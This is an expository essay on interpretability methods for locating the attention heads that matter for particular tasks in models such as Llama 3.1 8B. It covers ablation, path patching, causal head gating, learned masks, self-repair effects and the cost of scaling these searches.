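The search that takes the least compute scores every head on one known behaviour. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, the model reads 50 random tokens repeated four times, and a head's score is the average attention it gives to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. Five such sequences are enough to score every head in Llama 3 8B, which has the same 32 layers of 32 heads as Llama 3.1 8B. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more.

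Removing the top 1% of heads, about ten of them, cut the model's accuracy at recognising a repeating pattern of letters from 91.3% to 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers left it at 85.9%. A score that takes very little compute can therefore pick out important heads, but it misses those that do something it doesn't measure, such as the rhyme-matching head in Claude.

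Researchers can use ablation without first having an idea of what a head does. They remove each head in turn and measure how much worse the model performs on any task they choose. For a model with 1,024 heads, this takes 1,024 extra runs per prompt, or about 100,000 for 100 prompts. Removing every possible pair would take 523,776 runs per prompt, and removing every group of three would take 178 million. In practice, researchers rarely go beyond single heads and a few chosen groups.

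Activation patching takes just as much compute, since each intervention needs its own run. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes attribution patching, an approximation that needs less compute because it estimates the effect of patching every head from two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Like the neuron scores of Arora and colleagues, it multiplies the change in a component's output by a derivative.

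The estimate assumes that the result changes linearly with the head's output. This assumption is poor when a softmax attention weight is close to one, because a small change in the scores then has almost no effect, while a large change could redirect the head completely. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, the estimate and real patching mostly agreed on the top heads, so the estimate seems a reasonable way to shortlist heads for proper testing.

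### Following paths backwards

Path patching finds connections as well as heads. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the indirect object circuit. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) applied it to a task that models have probably rarely seen in training. The prompt gives examples of addition in which every answer is one too high, such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5". After "3+3=", a model that has picked up the pattern should answer 7.

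Ye and colleagues compared each such prompt with one that contained ordinary sums. Like Wang and colleagues, they worked backwards from the logits until they found no more heads with a large effect. This method avoids testing all 10^48 possible paths because it doesn't trace back from heads with little effect. Each important head still requires another round of tests on the heads before it.

In Llama 3 8B the search found 15 heads, 1.5% of the total, in three groups:

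- Five heads attend to the previous token in the examples, and seem to record that the answer differs from the expected sum.
- Three heads carry the "add one" rule from the examples to the final position.
- Seven heads in the last four layers seem to settle the answer.

When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of the three heads in the middle group with the outputs those heads produce on ordinary sums, the model went back to ordinary addition. Replacing three random heads did not have this effect. A random choice of three heads would have had a 1 in 178 million chance of picking this set.

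But the 15 heads explain only how the model learns to add one to its answer. Both prompts require addition, so the heads that add the numbers do much the same thing in each, and patching between the prompts barely reveals them. Ye and colleagues also set aside the MLP layers, although their early tests showed that these matter at some positions.

A search that discards small effects can also miss heads that matter together. In Gemma 2 9B, the model they studied most closely, Ye and colleagues kept heads that changed the result by more than 2%. The resulting circuit of 18 heads recovered 78% of the full model's shift from ordinary to off-by-one addition. They then tried adding each of the remaining heads to the circuit. Six of these together raised the figure to 89%, but adding a seventh lowered it to 82%.

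### Learning which heads to switch off

A search can also adjust all the heads at once. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, attach a gate to each head, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's result before W_O. For Llama 3.1 8B this adds 1,024 numbers to learn, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The procedure has three steps:

1. Training adjusts the gates to make the correct text as likely as possible.
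2. Starting from these values, training continues with a slight pressure to open every gate.
3. Starting from the same values as in step 2, a separate run applies a slight pressure to close every gate.

A gate that stays open under pressure to close belongs to a head that helps with the task. A gate that stays closed under pressure to open belongs to a head that interferes. If the gate simply follows the pressure, the head makes no difference. In symbols, where G⁺ is the gate's value after step 2 and G⁻ its value after step 3,

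helpful = G⁻

interfering = 1 − G⁺

irrelevant = G⁺ × (1 − G⁻)

A head with G⁺ = 0.95 and G⁻ = 0.05 scores 0.90 for irrelevance.

Fitting the gates takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters, and works on any text, including long written solutions to maths problems for which nobody could construct neat pairs of prompts. Nam and colleagues point out that the result identifies which heads matter but not what they do. The result can also change between runs. They repeated the procedure ten times for each task. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, where a head counts as helpful if it scored at least 0.5. The numbers of heads are converted from their percentages.

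| Task | Helpful in every run | Helpful in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 1.4% (about 14 heads) | 68.5% (about 700) |
| Common sense | 18.7% (about 190) | 60.3% (about 620) |
| Maths | 25.3% (about 260) | 75.0% (about 770) |

If either of two heads can do a job alone, pressure to close the gates will shut one and leave the other open, and which one stays open may depend on chance. Over ten runs, each head will probably count as helpful in some runs but not in all. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains many sets of heads that can each do the task, and that a head's role depends on which others are active. A single run finds one of these sets, which may not be the smallest.

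Other researchers use masks that switch heads fully on or off. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a search for heads that control whether a model reports the position of an injected signal. The mask for Llama 3.1 8B covers 3.1% of the heads, about 32. But each mask has to select a fixed number of heads, so the 3.1% is the size of an intervention that works and only weak evidence of how many heads the model uses.

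### How few heads a task needs

The idea that a model depends mostly on a few of its heads goes back to two 2019 pruning studies, by Voita and colleagues and by Michel and colleagues. Nam and colleagues summarise this line of research as showing that models can often lose many of their heads, sometimes most of them, with little effect on performance. The early experiments used small or older kinds of transformer. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues found something similar in OPT-66B, a model with 66 billion parameters. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, they could remove up to 70% of its heads with minimal decline across various tasks.

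Pruning shows how many heads a model can do without on the tests researchers run. Another task might still need the removed heads, and a different set of heads might have done the same work as the ones that were kept.

*Cognitive Mirrors* starts with eight kinds of reasoning step, such as retrieving a fact from the text, recalling one from memory, or doing a calculation, and looks for the heads behind each. It uses GPT-4o to break 570 questions into 3,402 smaller ones, each labelled with one kind of step. It then trains a classifier to predict the label from the outputs of a model's heads, and ranks the heads by how much each contributes to the prediction.

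A head can carry information about the type of question without helping to answer it, so the researchers also tested the top heads by scaling their outputs down to nearly zero. The table gives the share of answers from Llama 3.1 8B's chat version that stayed close to the original answer, whether or not they were correct.

| Kind of step | Random heads masked | Top heads for that step masked |
|---|---|---|
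| Retrieval | 84.7% | 8.2% |
| Knowledge recall | 83.8% | 38.4% |
| Calculation | 83.1% | 66.2% |
| Inference | 70.2% | 52.6% |
| Logical reasoning | 54.7% | 4.7% |
| Decision-making | 90.9% | 4.6% |

Masking the top heads hurts performance much more than masking random ones, especially for retrieval. On a separate set of 100 maths word problems, masking the calculation heads reduced accuracy from 82% to 38%.

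The evidence that each kind of step has its own heads is weaker. Masking the retrieval heads left only 33.3% of the answers to recall questions close to the original, slightly fewer than masking the recall heads did. On a second measure of similarity, masking the recall heads changed the answers more. Perhaps many questions labelled as recall also require the model to look back at the text.

The number of heads counted as important also depends heavily on the cut-off the researchers choose. With one fixed cut-off, inference has the fewest important heads of the eight kinds of step: 35, or 3.4% of the total. When the researchers instead cut each ranking where importance stops falling steeply, inference has 139 important heads and calculation has only 59.

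The largest model in these searches is a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how it picks an item, such as a fruit, from a list. They suspected that some heads encode "is this a fruit?" in their queries at the end of the prompt, so they moved queries from one prompt to another. If they were right, a head given its query from a prompt about fruit should attend to the fruit in a different list, even if the model had been asked to find a vehicle there.

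Patching one head in this way often didn't change the answer, because the other heads still had their original queries and could counteract it. Sharma and colleagues therefore learned a mask over all the heads, which selected 79 of the 5,120 (1.5%) in a 70B Llama model. Replacing the queries of these heads made the model choose the item that fitted the transplanted question 86% of the time. The same heads worked almost as well for finding a person by profession (84%), but hardly at all for finding a word that rhymes (4%).

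They then let the heads bring information to the last position only from the beginning-of-text token. On questions the model had answered correctly, accuracy fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they did the same to 79 random heads. Other ways of selecting an item gave similar results. But ablating the 64 heads that the search selected for counting matching items left accuracy at 90%, and ablating the 21 selected for checking whether a match existed left it at 99%. The model evidently has other ways to do these two tasks.

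The result also depends on the order of the prompt. Sharma and colleagues searched for heads using prompts that put the question after the list. When the question came first, transplanting the queries had almost no effect. The model could then check each item as it read it and mark the ones that matched, so at the end it only had to look for the mark. The 79 heads are therefore the heads for choosing from a list when the question comes last, which is a narrower task than choosing from a list in general.

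A few heads are enough for some tasks, but not for all. Nam and colleagues found that, on average across their four models, 26% of heads were helpful for syntax, 27% for common sense and 53% for maths. The circuits are much smaller partly because Ye and colleagues isolated a single step, while writing out a maths solution involves reading, planning, arithmetic and formatting. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 260 heads were helpful for maths in every run. With patience, a researcher could test all of the around 34,000 pairs these heads form, but not all of their about 10^78 subsets. Limiting the search to relevant heads therefore makes the combinations manageable only if the task is also narrow.

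### When other heads compensate

The biggest danger in testing heads one at a time is that removing one changes what the others do. In earlier work on the indirect object circuit, removing all three name movers reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5%. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports a similar effect for whole layers. After one attention layer was removed, a later one appeared to take over its function. As a result, a component's direct contribution to the logits predicted the damage from removing it much less well than one would expect.

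*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extends this finding to individual heads on ordinary text. In several models, later components made up for part of the loss, but the amount varied from head to head and the process was noisy, so researchers cannot correct for it by multiplying every result by the same factor.

Removing one head at a time can miss redundant heads. Suppose two heads each raise the logit of the right answer by 3, and the model answers correctly as long as at least one of them works. Removing either head leaves the answer unchanged, so a search that checks only the answers would miss both. The search has to remove both together to show that the model needs one of them. Testing every pair among a thousand heads would take about half a million tests per prompt, which single ablations were meant to avoid.

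Compensation can occur without a spare head switching on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the compensating parts oppose the signal all along. Suppose head A adds 3 to a logit, and head B responds to A's output by subtracting 1. Removing A also removes B's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 2. B seems to have repaired some of the damage, but it has only stopped subtracting.

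In this example, the ablation correctly measures what the model loses without A, but it understates what A itself contributes. Explaining how the model reaches its answer requires knowing about both A and B.

To test this idea, Ahmad and colleagues asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the preference for the right answer. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers varied their signal by an amount λ. At λ = 1 the neurons behave normally, at 0 they no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, and at −1 their signal is reversed. The researchers then measured how much each of a set of other components contributed to the right answer. If compensation is a switch, the contribution should stay level and then jump. If it is constant opposition, it should follow a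 straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is the part that does not depend on the varied signal, and γ is the strength of the response. A component with own = 1 and γ = −2 normally contributes 1 − 2 = −1, so it works against the right answer. With the signal removed, it contributes 1. The component follows the same rule in both cases, though someone who looked only at these two cases might conclude that it had changed its behavior to compensate for the missing signal.

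Of the 81 later components that the varied neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues applied the same test to the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that the intervention could affect followed the rule, and all seven opposed the signal.

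This is good evidence that some apparent repair is opposition that was already there, but weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that compensation has a single explanation. Three of the ten heads did not fit that explanation, and the main experiment covers one kind of question and mostly concerns neurons. The researchers also chose components that write words related to truth and falsity, so the share that oppose the signal may not be as large elsewhere.

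Setting a component to zero, setting it to its average, and giving it a value from another prompt correspond to different values of λ, and λ can vary between prompts even with the same method. If the other components respond in proportion to the disturbance, these methods will produce different estimates of the same component's importance. Two studies may therefore rank a model's heads differently only because they disturbed them by different amounts.

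### Different circuits with a shared core

Redundancy also makes it hard to compare two searches. If two prompts yield different sets of connections, the model may handle the prompts differently, or the searches may have found two parts of the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations with a copying task in five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They changed only how common the words were.

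The search method, ACDC, starts from every connection between components. It replaces what one connection carries with its value from a corrupted prompt, discards the connection if the output hardly changes, and moves on to the next. This is thorough but slow. The largest model has 384 heads and 80,581 connections, and Llama 3.1 8B would have about 543,000 connections counted the same way. The searches produced 75 circuits and took around 736 hours of GPU time in total.

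Makou and colleagues also tried gradient methods that need less compute, including EAP-IG, which Li and Subramani had used to compare circuits of heads with circuits of neurons. For the models above 160 million parameters, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2 to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99%. Makou and colleagues suggest that ranking connections separately can select ones that do not join up. EAP-IG does well on a standard benchmark, so the gap may be smaller for other tasks.

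In the largest model, most of the difference between the circuits for common and rare words came from the search itself. Circuits for words of different frequency shared on average 37% of their combined connections, while circuits from two searches with equally common words shared only 39%.

Makou and colleagues then tested whether the differences mattered. Connections found in only one word group's circuit helped with the other groups 81 to 97% as much as with their own. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The smaller set shared by all of them recovered only 14 to 71%, and it recovered the least in the largest model. So the circuits have a common mechanism, but some of its parts can replace others. This resembles what Nam and colleagues found in larger models, where few heads helped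 with syntax in every run but most helped in at least one.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the tests detected the difference. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave results consistent with those for copying. Both tasks are simple, however, and a single mechanism seems less likely for something as varied as written maths.

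Makou and colleagues also found that testing a circuit as a list of heads can make it look more accurate than it is. Many studies keep all the outgoing connections of every component in the circuit, including those the search rejected. Keeping only the selected connections lowered measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Finding the right heads is therefore easier than finding how they interact, and a test that keeps all their connections cannot confirm those interactions.

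### Whether coverage keeps pace with model size

Describing every head in a model is already feasible. By June 2026 there were dashboards for about 36,000 heads in 37 models, an average of roughly 970 per model, which is slightly fewer than Llama 3.1 8B has. Adding Llama 3.1 405B, which has 16,128 heads, would increase the total by almost half.

Hayes and colleagues generated programs to imitate the attention patterns of 1,664 heads for about $150, or nine cents per head. At that rate, programs for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B would cost roughly $92, and those for the 405B model about $1,450. The largest model in their study had only 3 billion parameters, so the real cost could differ, especially if longer texts are needed to identify what heads do in larger models.

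Describing the earlier-to-later pairs would cost far more. At nine cents each, which is again only an extrapolation, they would cost about $46,000 for the 8B model and $11.6 million for the 405B model.

As models grow, the work of testing heads increases faster than the work of describing them, because a larger model has more heads and each run also takes longer. Removing each head in turn from the 405B model would take about 16 times as many runs as for the 8B model, each with about 50 times the arithmetic, or around 800 times as much computation in total. A gradient estimate covers all the heads at once, so the computation it needs grows only about 50-fold.

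Learned masks avoid the extra runs in the same way, which helps explain how Sharma and colleagues, a university group, could search a 70-billion-parameter model on workstations. But they had to run a new search for each of their six tasks. A complete account of the model would need a search for every task it can do, and the number of those tasks can't be inferred from the number of heads.
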